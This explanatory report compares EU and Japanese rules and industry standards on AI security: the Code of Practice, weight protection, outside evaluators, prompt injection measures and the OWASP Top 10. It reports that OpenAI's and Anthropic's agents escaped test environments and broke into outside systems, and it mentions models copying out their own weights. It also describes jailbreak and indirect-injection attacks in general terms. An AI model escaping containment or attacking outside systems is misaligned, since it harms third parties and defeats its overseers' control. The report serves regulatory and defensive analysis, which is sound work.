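The Code sets no number for "sufficiently robust". Each company sets its own threshold, but the safety margin has to be appropriate to the risk. A company might reasonably tolerate one successful jailbreak in 100 attempts if the result is an insulting poem, but not if it is a usable plan for a biological weapon.

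### Protecting the weights

The Code is much more specific about theft. A signatory must set a security goal that states which attackers its defences are meant to keep out. These must include outsiders roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, and who have their own attack infrastructure but no access to the company. Article 15 contains no such threat model.

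Signatories must also plan for insiders and "other expected threat actors". It isn't clear whether the latter include foreign intelligence services, which can spend far more than €1 million. But the goal must take account of what the model can do, so a company with a very dangerous model would struggle to justify ignoring these services.

Most of the measures are good corporate security practice. A signatory must keep a register of every place that holds the weights, encrypt the weights, review who can access them at least every six months, and vet staff who have access. It may instead use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The insider threats covered include AI models, so a signatory must also run models in isolated environments to reduce the chance that one copies its own weights out. OpenAI's agents later escaped from such an environment.

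The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) exempts a model from these security commitments if its capabilities are inferior to those of some model whose weights anyone can download. This makes some sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But a company that never signed the Code can loosen the commitments of those that did by publishing a strong model. "Inferior" is also hard to apply when one model is better at biology and the other at programming. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so an exempt signatory may still have to show adequate security in another way.

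### Outside evaluators and evidence

Companies that test their own models have an interest in good results, so signatories must also have independent evaluators, who don't depend on them financially, test a model for systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one they can already treat as safe. They are also exempt if they looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

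Evaluators should get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Samwald and colleagues consider it appropriate to give them at least 20 business days for most tests.

After release, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access and may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This protects evaluators better than the US Justice Department's policy on security research, which leaves companies free to sue. But the company publishes the criteria for choosing evaluators, and someone who finds a flaw without being one of them may not be covered.

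The more a signatory's safety case relies on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. A laboratory that argues its model knows too little to help build a weapon has to test the model's knowledge. A laboratory that argues a filter would stop such help has to attack the filter, using methods at least as good as those of the people likely to misuse the model. It must also consider whether anyone has already got past the safeguard and how likely the safeguard is to weaken over time.

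The company sends the AI Office a report describing the results and each safeguard's limits, normally by the time it releases the model. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a jailbreak works in 2 per cent of trials, five random trials have only about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^5) of including a success. Officials therefore have to rely mainly on the complete results, which the company must also supply, or ask for more samples.

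Signatories also accept deadlines for reporting incidents. They have two days if their model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved, so a five-day deadline does little to help a victim if the company takes months to notice, as Anthropic did with its model's January break-in.

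### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Bertuzzi notes that Meta declined to sign. The list also doesn't include DeepSeek or Alibaba, two Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

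A company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU must comply with Article 55 even if it doesn't sign the Code. Without signing, it has to show compliance some other way, which the Commission expects to be more work. Signatories don't get immunity, because following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. They can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

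### What the Commission can do

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

The European Commission can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and this access may match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't watch how officials test the model. It may appoint outside experts, but when judging their independence it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. This may rule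 out some of the most experienced people, since few organisations can test advanced models and AI laboratories hire many of them.

If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is apparent evidence of an infringement. A recall works well for a model that runs on the provider's own computers, but it can't retrieve weights that people have downloaded.

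According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has to show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must take the provider's commitments under the Code into account. Supplying misleading information is itself grounds for a fine. The provider can reply to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

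The AI Office's enforcement may be limited more by its staffing than by its legal powers. Before those powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. People disagree about what the office should prioritize. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that the Commission must not spend its resources "solely" on cyberattacks and loss of control, and should also consider fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, hoped that the office would avoid "niche concerns" and follow the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms.

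### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during tests gave the Commission its first big case. Officials said at the end of July that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By early September the Commission had sent its first reported requests for information, to developers it didn't name, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

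In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies and how the two laboratories had changed their risk assessments since. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

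On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still the position on 6 December.

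### Does the research exemption cover the break-ins?

Some lawyers think the Commission has no case, because the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites two such exemptions. Article 2(8) excludes this work from the law, and Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before release. If the agents were running on unreleased models, Article 55 arguably did not apply.

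Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's view that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This is a sensible policy, since an escaped agent can hurt people whether or not it is for sale. But it fits the text of the rules less well, because a company normally places a product on the market by supplying it to customers, and nobody supplied these agents to Hugging Face.

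Bloomberg's sources also argued that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. By signing the Code, both companies also recognised that they should assess risks during development, before a model reaches the market. However, a voluntary code can't widen the scope of the law behind it, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the law.

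The Commission would have a stronger case over models already on sale, because the exemption covers work done before release and offers little protection to a company testing a model it already sold. Even if the break-ins themselves fall outside the Act, they were evidence of what similar models might do. Under the Code, a serious incident with one model can oblige a signatory to update its report on another. The Commission could therefore ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic revised their assessments of released models once they knew about the break-ins, and it reportedly asked something similar.

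Without some exemption, a university team might need a compliance department before running an experiment, and fear of fines could discourage the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires. But laboratories often test models with their safeguards switched off, as OpenAI did, so a complete exemption would remove the Act's protection when an escape is most dangerous.

### How far should developers answer for their users?

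Nobody supposes that OpenAI or Anthropic meant their agents to attack anyone. Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer does harm on purpose. One view is that only the customer is responsible, just as a burglar, not the crowbar's maker, is responsible for a break-in. The developer can't know what the customer intends, and Henderson and Lemley observed that a phishing email can look the same as an honest one. Monitoring customers closely enough to catch the dishonest ones also means reading many private conversations.

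The crowbar comparison is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's computers. A hardware shop can't see how a crowbar is used after selling it, but the developer handles every request to the model. One courteous email about payment details gives no sign of misuse, but the developer can notice when one account requests 5,000 of them, each in the name of a different bank, and close the account. Its responsibility should therefore depend on what it can reasonably see and stop, given the expense and the loss of privacy involved.

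The EU requires providers to reduce the chance that their models make large-scale harm much easier, but Article 55 doesn't make them answerable for each fraud or give victims a right to compensation. Ordinary criminal law still covers small-time fraudsters. Much everyday misuse falls in the wide gap between a single phishing email and a systemic risk.

The disagreement is sharpest over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. After publication, the developer can't see who uses the model, suspend an account or update copies people have already downloaded. People who favour publication can argue that developers shouldn't be responsible for what they no longer control. They can add that open weights let outside researchers study a model, let a hospital use one without sending patient records to another company, and stop a few firms from controlling the technology. The Code itself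 lists concentration of power among the risks companies should consider.

The opposing argument is that a developer that gives up control has chosen to do so. If it knows that a model could help a terrorist and that modest extra training would remove the model's refusals, it can foresee the result before publishing. Because it cannot withdraw the model afterwards, the decision to publish deserves more care than the release of a model behind a login page.

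The Code comes closer to this second view. Its security commitments end when the weights become public, because theft is no longer a risk, but it still requires misuse safeguards that suit the way the company releases the model and withstand fine-tuning attacks. Refusals alone would rarely meet that standard, so a developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, perhaps because it never learned the material, or that the ability adds little to what people can already get. A developer that can show neither should keep the weights private, at least at first.

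For the most capable models this could amount to a ban on open release, which is a serious drawback. A ban seems justified where the possible harm is a biological attack, but much less so where the model only writes better phishing emails than its predecessor. The rule is also limited in practice, because the Code binds only companies that signed it, and a developer outside the EU can publish weights that Europeans then download. Article 55 may apply to that developer too, but a fine would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

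### The five points

| Point | Article 55 | Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers of models with systemic risk, by law | Signatories, voluntarily |
| Against which attacker | Not stated | Thieves with the resources of a ten-person professional team, insiders, and users who jailbreak or retrain the model |
| To protect what | The public, the model and its physical infrastructure | The same, with four risks that companies must always consider |
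| To what level | "Adequate" cybersecurity, with no stated limit on systemic risk | Risk that is "acceptable" under criteria the company sets and justifies |
| Shown by what evidence | Documented evaluations, including adversarial testing | Outside evaluations, attacks on the safeguards and a report to the AI Office |

Most of this evidence goes to officials rather than customers. Signatories publish summaries of their reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive details. An employer choosing a model for its chatbot may therefore learn that a laboratory tested its safeguards but not how often they failed. Even the full report might not help, because a model can be very good at refusing to discuss nerve agents and still follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice.

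## What does Japan ask of developers and providers?

The Japanese government asks companies to take many of the security precautions that the EU requires for high-risk systems and leading models. Its guidelines are voluntary, whereas a company that neglects these precautions in the EU can be fined. In March 2026, the government updated its general guidelines on AI and published a technical guideline on security. The technical guideline deals at length with prompt injection, an attack that Article 15 of the EU's AI Act doesn't name.

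### From the 2017 draft to the 2026 guidelines

At a meeting of G7 ministers in April 2016, Japan proposed principles for AI research and development. In 2017 its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications followed up with draft guidelines for international discussion. The draft's safety principle covered harm to life, body or property through machinery that an AI system controls. A separate principle covered security.

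The security principle started from the three usual aims of information security: confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping the service running). It also asked developers to consider reliability and robustness. Reliability meant that a system operated as intended, without unauthorised third parties steering it. Robustness meant tolerance of physical attacks and accidents, whereas the AI Act later reserved the word for faults. Like Article 15(5) of the AI Act, the draft left unclear whether a user with a valid login can be an unauthorised third party.

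The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the government adopted in March 2019, addressed society as a whole and had no separate principle on safety. The security principle acknowledged that AI could not respond appropriately to rare events or deliberate attacks, and it warned society against depending on one or a few AI systems.

In April 2024 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry merged three earlier guidelines, including the 2017 draft, into one document based on the Social Principles. The current version is *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026). The ministries call it "non-binding soft law". They argue that legislation lags behind the technology and that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation, which Japan wants partly because its workforce is shrinking. Companies may still lose business if the public judges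 their efforts inadequate.

The guidelines apply to public bodies as well as companies. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) notes that the ministries treat the guidelines as a "living document", open to continuous updates, and are considering a handbook and a chatbot to help companies use them.

### Safety and security as separate principles

The two ministries address three kinds of organisation. A developer builds AI models and systems, a provider puts them into products or services, and a business user uses them at work. For the company chatbot, these are the AI laboratory, the software firm and the employer. One organisation can have several roles. The guidelines do not cover private individuals or companies that only supply data.

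The ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) lists "safety" and "ensuring security" separately among the ten common principles that apply. Under safety, organisations should analyse risks, take countermeasures, and prevent damage from uses that deviate from the intended purpose, as far as they can control them. Under security, they should maintain the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, take measures that are reasonable given the technology of the time, and keep up with new methods of attack.

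Intentional misuse can therefore fall under safety, while hacking mostly falls under security. If an employee uses the chatbot to write phishing emails, nobody has broken its security, but the software firm should still try to prevent what damage it can. The EU similarly covers foreseeable misuse in Article 9 and attacks in Article 15.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Plan for use in unexpected conditions and set clear policies on safe use | Build in protection from the start and follow new attacks at each stage of development |
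| Provider | Stay within the developer's intended scope and check periodically that people use the system properly | Build in protection from the start, follow the latest risks and try to remove weaknesses |
| Business user | Follow the provider's instructions and understand how accurate the output is | Follow the provider's security instructions |

The employer's only specific duty on security is to follow the software firm's instructions, so it depends on the firm to write good ones. Developers and providers should tell the other parties about foreseeable risks and their remedies, which may help. But the ministries don't ask them to report how well a system resisted attacks in testing, whereas the AI Act does for high-risk systems.

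### The Hiroshima Process

The ministries also ask every company to follow the guiding principles of the Hiroshima AI Process where relevant. Japan launched the process in May 2023, during its G7 presidency, to work out common rules for generative AI. By December the G7 had agreed on the principles, which are for everyone involved with advanced AI, and a more detailed code of conduct for the organisations that develop it.

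Two of the principles reproduced in the ministries' outline directly concern attacks. After release, organisations should find and reduce vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse. They should also invest in "robust security controls", including physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. The code of conduct suggests measures such as internal and external red teaming and protection of model weights.

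Since February 2025, organisations have been able to report voluntarily on how they follow the Hiroshima code. By March 2026, 25 had done so, according to the two ministries, and nine of them were Japanese companies. The OECD publishes the reports on its website, where customers can read them, whereas most of the evidence under the EU's Code of Practice goes to officials. But the Hiroshima code doesn't define a minimum attacker to defend against, while the European code specifies a ten-person team of thieves.

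### A law without penalties

Japan's AI law, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology, came into full effect in September 2025. Its main purpose is to promote AI. The government can investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and can give advice, but the Act imposes no penalties on developers or providers, so the government cannot use it to fine a company for weak security.

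Article 13 of the Act requires the government to issue a guideline on the appropriate development and use of AI. The government's AI Strategic Headquarters adopted one in December 2025. The two ministries explain that it, too, is meant to encourage voluntary efforts. Companies that use AI must still follow other laws. For example, an employer whose chatbot leaks payroll files may have broken the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, whether or not it followed the AI guidelines.

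### The technical guideline on security

In March 2026 the communications ministry published its most detailed advice, *AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026), or "Guideline on technical measures for ensuring AI security". It is for developers and providers, and mainly covers large language models and systems that contain them.

The ministry uses a definition of AI security from the Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body. It defines AI security as a state in which improper operation doesn't cause confidential information to leak or an AI system to change or stop unintentionally. This covers two of the three aims in the payroll example, protecting the files and keeping the chatbot running as intended, but it less obviously covers the harm that people do with an AI system.

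The ministry doesn't apply this limit entirely consistently. It classes jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, following OWASP, the organisation that ranks software risks, and one of its examples is a user who gets a model to write malicious software. This doesn't leak secrets or stop a service, so it falls within the limit only if disobeying the safety rules counts as an unintended change to the system. But when a member of the public commenting on a draft asked the ministry to add the mass production of disinformation to the threats, it replied by repeating the definition.

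### Why prompt injection and denial of service?

The ministry concentrates on prompt injection and denial-of-service attacks because an attacker can generally carry them out just by entering text, which makes them comparatively likely. It gives much less space to data poisoning, supplying a doctored model and model extraction, which need either some preparation, such as getting corrupted material into the training data, or persistent access to the model.

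Denial of service can cost a provider money even if the chatbot never goes down. An attacker may make the model generate needless text or call its tools repeatedly, and the provider pays for the computing. Another attack uses up the quota of requests the provider has bought from the model's developer, which cuts off other users.

Several companies found the choice of threats poorly justified. The online retailer Rakuten and the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, pointed out that the Japan AI Safety Institute had already published a much fuller list of attacks. The ministry answered that the chosen attacks were likely and had a large impact. That is a reasonable way to set priorities for a typical chatbot, but it doesn't suit every company. For example, poisoned data may be a bigger threat to a hospital that trains a model on its own records. The ministry does advise companies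 to weigh the likelihood and impact of threats case by case.

### Which measure answers which attack

The ministry lists six kinds of measure and marks the attacks that each mainly addresses.

| Measure | Who takes it | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model on safety rules and on which instructions come first | Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
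| Put restrictions in the system prompt | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check what the user enters | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check outside material that the model reads | Provider | – | Yes | – |
| Check the output | Provider | Yes | Yes | – |
| Limit the permissions of connected software | Provider | Yes | Yes | – |

A measure can still be useful where the table has a dash. For example, the guideline's annex, *別添（付属資料）* (2026), recommends limiting the length of answers to reduce the impact of denial-of-service attacks, which the table marks with a dash. For the lesser threats, the ministry suggests checking where training data and ready-made models come from, and hiding the word probabilities that help people copy a model.

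Suppose an employee asks the company chatbot about parental leave. A filter checks the question before it reaches the model. The software fetches some documents, and a filter checks those too. The model writes an answer under the restrictions in its system prompt, and another filter checks the answer before the employee sees it. The software can open only files that this employee is allowed to read.

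According to the annex, a filter that uses a list of forbidden words is simple and fast but may miss unknown attacks. A second language model can judge the meaning of a text, but it sometimes judges wrongly and may slow the service. The ministry therefore recommends using both, since they fail in different ways.

The provider can also label outside material so that the model treats it as information, not instructions. It can rate sources by reliability, for example marking an official announcement as highly reliable and an anonymous forum post as unreliable. These labels should help, but they are only more text, so the model may still follow an instruction hidden in the material.

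Limiting permissions is the strongest of these measures because it works even after an attacker has manipulated the model. The annex describes an attack in which a user gets the model to write a command that deletes every file on a computer. The command works if the software that runs it has administrator rights, but fails if the software has only the rights it needs. Likewise, a chatbot can't reveal payroll files that the software never passes to it.

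Permissions help less when the user is allowed to see the confidential information. A payroll manager's chatbot has to open payroll files, and a supplier's document could contain hidden instructions to send them out, so the provider needs to control where the information can go. If an attack could make a user's browser contact an outside server, the annex suggests asking the user for permission before the connection is made, which it describes as effective to some extent.

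### Does safety training also provide security?

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests and to prioritize some instructions, such as the system prompt, over others. They do this for AI safety in general, which in the Japanese guidelines includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as protection from attack. The ministry argues that this training also contributes to security. For example, a model that has learned not to disclose confidential information should be harder to trick into doing so.

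The ministry adds that a malicious attacker may use more cunning inputs than an ordinary user, so some systems will need more advanced measures or more layers of protection. Training that lowers the average loss may leave the worst-case loss high, because an attacker keeps looking for wording that the training didn't cover.

To help researchers study such wording, Japan's National Institute of Informatics released an online game called Ailbreak, in which players attack a language model. The ministry reports that the game collected about 58,000 entries, of which 8,911 (roughly 15 per cent) were successful attacks.

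That percentage depends on what players chose to try, how skilled they were, how often they repeated themselves and how hard the game's tasks were, so it isn't the failure rate of any company's chatbot. Suppose 100 players each make ten attempts and succeed only on the last. Every player has succeeded, but only 10 per cent of the entries have. If one player then shares the winning wording and everyone successfully enters it ten more times, the success rate rises to 55 per cent, although the model hasn't changed.

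A company's chatbot also has different instructions, filters and permissions from those in a game. An attack that makes a model produce forbidden text may still fail if a filter catches the output. The entries are more useful as test attacks that developers can run against their own systems before and after adding a safeguard.

### The Japan AI Safety Institute's guides

The Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024, publishes one guide to evaluating AI safety and one to red teaming. Both are for developers and providers of systems built on language models, including models that handle images. The ministry intends companies to use these guides alongside its own guideline, first adopting the measures and then testing whether they work.

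The institute's evaluation guide treats security as one of several perspectives from which to assess a system. The aim is to minimise the effects of malicious attacks and of human error, such as wrong settings. This is broader than the ministry's guideline, which focuses on attacks. The consulting firm PwC asked the ministry to list configuration mistakes among the main threats, but the ministry only added a footnote saying that they deserve attention. Break-ins during AI companies' tests later in 2026 showed how much damage a wrong setting can do.

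The red-teaming guide covers planning attacks from an attacker's point of view, assessing the results and using them to improve the system. It includes a case similar to the company chatbot. The ministry's draft already recommended red teaming to find threats. Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, objected that providers also need to check their own safeguards, and the ministry then added a note that red teaming matters for that too. A software firm can't rely on the laboratory's tests alone, because the laboratory never saw the firm's document search or the employer's files.

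The institute has also released an evaluation tool with some test data on security. Other public research bodies are building a safety benchmark and a system that generates test prompts automatically. Cisco wanted the ministry to describe what a good testing tool should do instead of naming specific tools, which may soon be out of date. The ministry kept the names and said they were the main tools Japanese public bodies had released.

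### Two chatbots

The ministry works through two imaginary services, both built on a model from an outside supplier.

The first is a chatbot that answers staff questions from an organisation's internal documents. The expected attacker is a user who tries to extract data from the document store through a crafted prompt or a file in the store. The recommended measures are safety training, system prompt restrictions, limited permissions, and checks on inputs, documents and outputs.

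The second chatbot answers the public using information from the internet. A user might try to steal its system prompt or overload the service, and someone else might hide instructions on a web page that the chatbot reads. The ministry recommends the same measures, except limiting the chatbot's permissions. This makes some sense, because the chatbot fetches only public information and has no confidential documents. But if the provider later lets it look up customers' orders, limiting its permissions becomes essential, so the provider should repeat the analysis whenever it connects the chatbot to something new.

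The staff chatbot is almost the same as the company chatbot that answers questions about parental leave, but in the ministry's example the attacker is an insider. An outsider can also get a document into the store if employees save suppliers' invoices there. The recommended document checks apply in both cases, but a company that follows the example too literally may focus on monitoring staff and overlook documents that arrive from outside.

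### The exclusion of AI agents

The ministry left AI agents out of the technical guideline because the technology is changing too fast for it to settle on the threats and countermeasures specific to them yet. The expert group that drafted the text took the same position. The AI Security Subcommittee (2025) expected that agents, and the common protocol that connects them to other programs, might bring different kinds of threats or make existing ones more serious.

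Several companies objected. Cisco told the ministry that it was contradictory to name agents as a new threat and then exclude them, especially since the guideline covers the "orchestrator", the software that links a model to outside systems. Cisco argued that such a system is already an agent if it has a loop that feeds results back to the model. Fujitsu said firms and local governments were rapidly adopting agents and asked for at least minimal advice. The security company Palo Alto Networks said the risk had shifted from single bad inputs and outputs to failures of behaviour.

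The ministry replied that an orchestrator follows a plan defined in advance, while an agent makes its own decisions. This distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply to a product that usually follows a plan and makes its own decisions when something goes wrong. Providers also can't easily use it to tell whether the guideline covers a chatbot that may choose among several tools.

Four months after the ministry published the guideline, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The ministry was right that agents would bring new problems, but because the guideline doesn't cover agents, it now leaves out some of the most serious incidents. Many of its measures still apply to agents. For instance, the ministry's annex recommends asking users to confirm actions that could significantly affect them, a safeguard that worked when Wang and colleagues tested it on incidents they had recreated.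 The general guidelines also define AI agents and apply to all AI systems, so a company that deploys an agent should still follow their principles on safety and security.

### No guarantee and no assignment of responsibility

The ministry warns that the nature of AI makes the causes of threats difficult to remove completely, even with all the measures in place. Companies should therefore combine several measures to reduce the risk. This is more realistic than UNESCO's call to eliminate vulnerabilities, but it leaves open who should bear the remaining risk. The ministry says its purpose is to help each organisation choose reasonable measures for its circumstances, not to determine who is responsible for a threat.

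Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing and AI models, pressed the ministry for a system of shared responsibility that included users, because a developer can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Hirota Kaihatsu, a company worried about small software businesses, wanted more of the responsibility to fall on the large companies that run the models. It argued that a firm that only passes text between its customers and another company's model can hardly judge whether a request is malicious. The ministry told both that the guideline doesn't decide who is responsible.

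Caution is reasonable because responsibility depends on contracts and on what each party could have prevented. But the software firm and the employer will still have to settle who is responsible after a leak, and a guideline describing their usual roles would give them a starting point. NACS, an association of consumer advisers and counsellors, suggested that developers could give providers a standard sheet of security information, like the safety data sheets that accompany chemicals. The ministry said it would bear the idea in mind.

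Although the measures are voluntary, adopting them may help a company sue over a stolen trade secret. Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects information as a trade secret only if it is useful, not publicly known, and managed as a secret by its owner. The ministry believes that a company can meet the last condition, even if an AI system leaks the data, by managing the data properly in a system that has the recommended measures. When the manufacturer Toshiba asked whether this protection now required the measures, the ministry said that it didn't, and that adopting them was only one factor in the decision.

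### Voluntary or mandatory measures?

The ministry consulted the public from 26 December 2025 to 29 January 2026 and received 52 submissions, 14 from organisations and 38 from individuals. It published point-by-point replies.

NACS wanted every developer and provider covered by the guideline to take at least a minimum set of measures, and it thought the government should consider making this a legal obligation in the future. It also found the draft unclear about which measures businesses of different sizes and types should take. For important services such as public administration, medicine and finance, it wanted advanced measures to be compulsory. Its main argument was that consumers can't see inside an AI system or detect its faults, yet they suffer when a company's protection is inadequate.

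The ministry replied that it had noted the opinion and would refer to it when considering future policy. It gave the same reply to many other comments. One individual asked it either to require companies to take the measures or to publish a list of AI services that met the guideline, and received a similar answer. Another wrote that most people would ignore a guideline without penalties, and the ministry replied only that it had noted the opinion.

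Companies generally supported the guideline but feared overly rigid demands. Amazon Web Services argued that requirements nobody can meet would hold back the industry, and that the government should state the outcomes it wants and leave the methods to companies. Cisco warned of the cost of a separate Japanese standard, and the ministry assured it that the guideline didn't create one. The Japan Association of New Economy worried that uniform filters would block figurative language in advertisements. It described a test in which a harassment detection tool flagged legitimate exchanges about a business's own content.

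Industry sometimes asked for stronger wording. Rakuten and the Japan Association of New Economy wanted the ministry to call checks on training data "indispensable" rather than say they may be important in some cases. The ministry refused because the need for checks depends on what a system is for.

Many illustrators and other creators wrote that they feared the ministry would treat their use of Nightshade and similar tools as a data poisoning attack. One compared companies that train without permission on pictures altered with these tools to a burglar who complains about being caught by the householder's precautions. The ministry answered that the guideline describes attacks in general, doesn't decide whether a particular act is one, and sets no penalties. The creators didn't get the explicit exemption they wanted, but the guideline isn't binding, so it can't make their tools illegal.

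The ministry added a footnote on tampering with the documents that a chatbot consults, improved its advice on storing passwords and other secrets, and added OWASP to its list of information sources. But it didn't change the scope, the voluntary status or the refusal to assign responsibility.

The case for voluntary measures is strongest for particular techniques. A law that listed the filters of early 2026 might already be out of date, and it would have left out agents. NACS's argument is stronger for services like a tax office's chatbot, whose users can't protect themselves by choosing a competitor. The government could require such services to limit permissions, test for attacks and disclose the results without prescribing any particular filter. This would meet much of the demand for flexibility, although small providers would still need help paying for testing.

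### The five points

| Point | AI Guidelines for Business | Technical guideline on security |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers, providers and business users, voluntarily | Developers and providers, voluntarily |
| Against which attacker | Outside attackers in general, with some misuse covered under safety | Mainly people who can enter text or plant it where the model will read it |
| To protect what | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Confidential information and the system's intended operation |
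| To what level | "Reasonable measures" for the technology of the time | Measures that each organisation considers reasonable |
| Shown by what evidence | Documentation and information for the other parties | Red teaming and evaluation, with no required result |

The technical guideline gives the most detail on measures, which aren't one of the five points. A software firm could adopt all six kinds of measures and still not know whether its chatbot leaks payroll files once in ten attacks or once in 10,000. But the ministry also suggests that government bodies consult the guideline when they buy AI. A public office could require the measures in its contract, along with a test and a maximum success rate for attacks.

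## What do industry and standards bodies ask?

Engineering associations, trade groups and standards bodies also write guidance on AI security. Since about 2016, this guidance has grown from single sentences into long lists of attacks and defenses. Most of the new detail concerns hacking. Companies get much less advice about misuse by authorized users, although some of the earliest authors worried about misuse as much as hacking.

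### Early principles

The engineering association IEEE included a general principle on misuse in *Ethically Aligned Design*, its guidance on autonomous and intelligent systems. It asked creators to guard against every potential misuse, which no creator can do, but it made more modest recommendations. It recommended that creators learn how people might misuse a system and design it to give them fewer opportunities. The IEEE also wanted to educate the public, and suggested that police officers could give talks on AI as they already do on safety in schools. It evidently counted attacks as misuse, since its examples were the hacking of driverless cars and the Twitter users who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

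The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, published AI policy principles in 2017. On security, it mainly encouraged governments to use strong encryption and companies to share information about attacks voluntarily. The Partnership on AI, which several of the largest technology companies founded in 2016, committed its members to work towards AI that is robust and operates within secure limits. Neither text lists the attacks engineers should prepare for or gives customers a way to check whether a company has kept its promise.

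### The OWASP Top 10

OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, publishes a Top 10 list of risks for applications built on language models and suggests measures against each. The 2026 edition replaced the 2025 one in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new ranking, and Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) compares it with the old one.

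| Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Crafted text makes the model follow an attacker | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals private data | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The system has too much power to act by itself | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A model, dataset or program from outside is flawed or doctored | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model | 4 | 5 |
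| Unbounded consumption | Someone runs up costs or exhausts the service | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or programs act on false output | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Users see text meant only for the model | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index that the system searches for documents has flaws | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

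Practitioners' votes alone used to determine the order of the Top 10. According to Help Net Security, votes now count for 75 per cent, and 6,639 records from public databases count for the rest. Misinformation rose two places because it came near the top in the records, although voters put it near the bottom. It usually has no attacker behind it, so the Top 10 covers more than attacks.

Giving the records only a quarter of the weight was prudent. OWASP describes them as real-world incidents, but vulnerability databases mostly list flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them.

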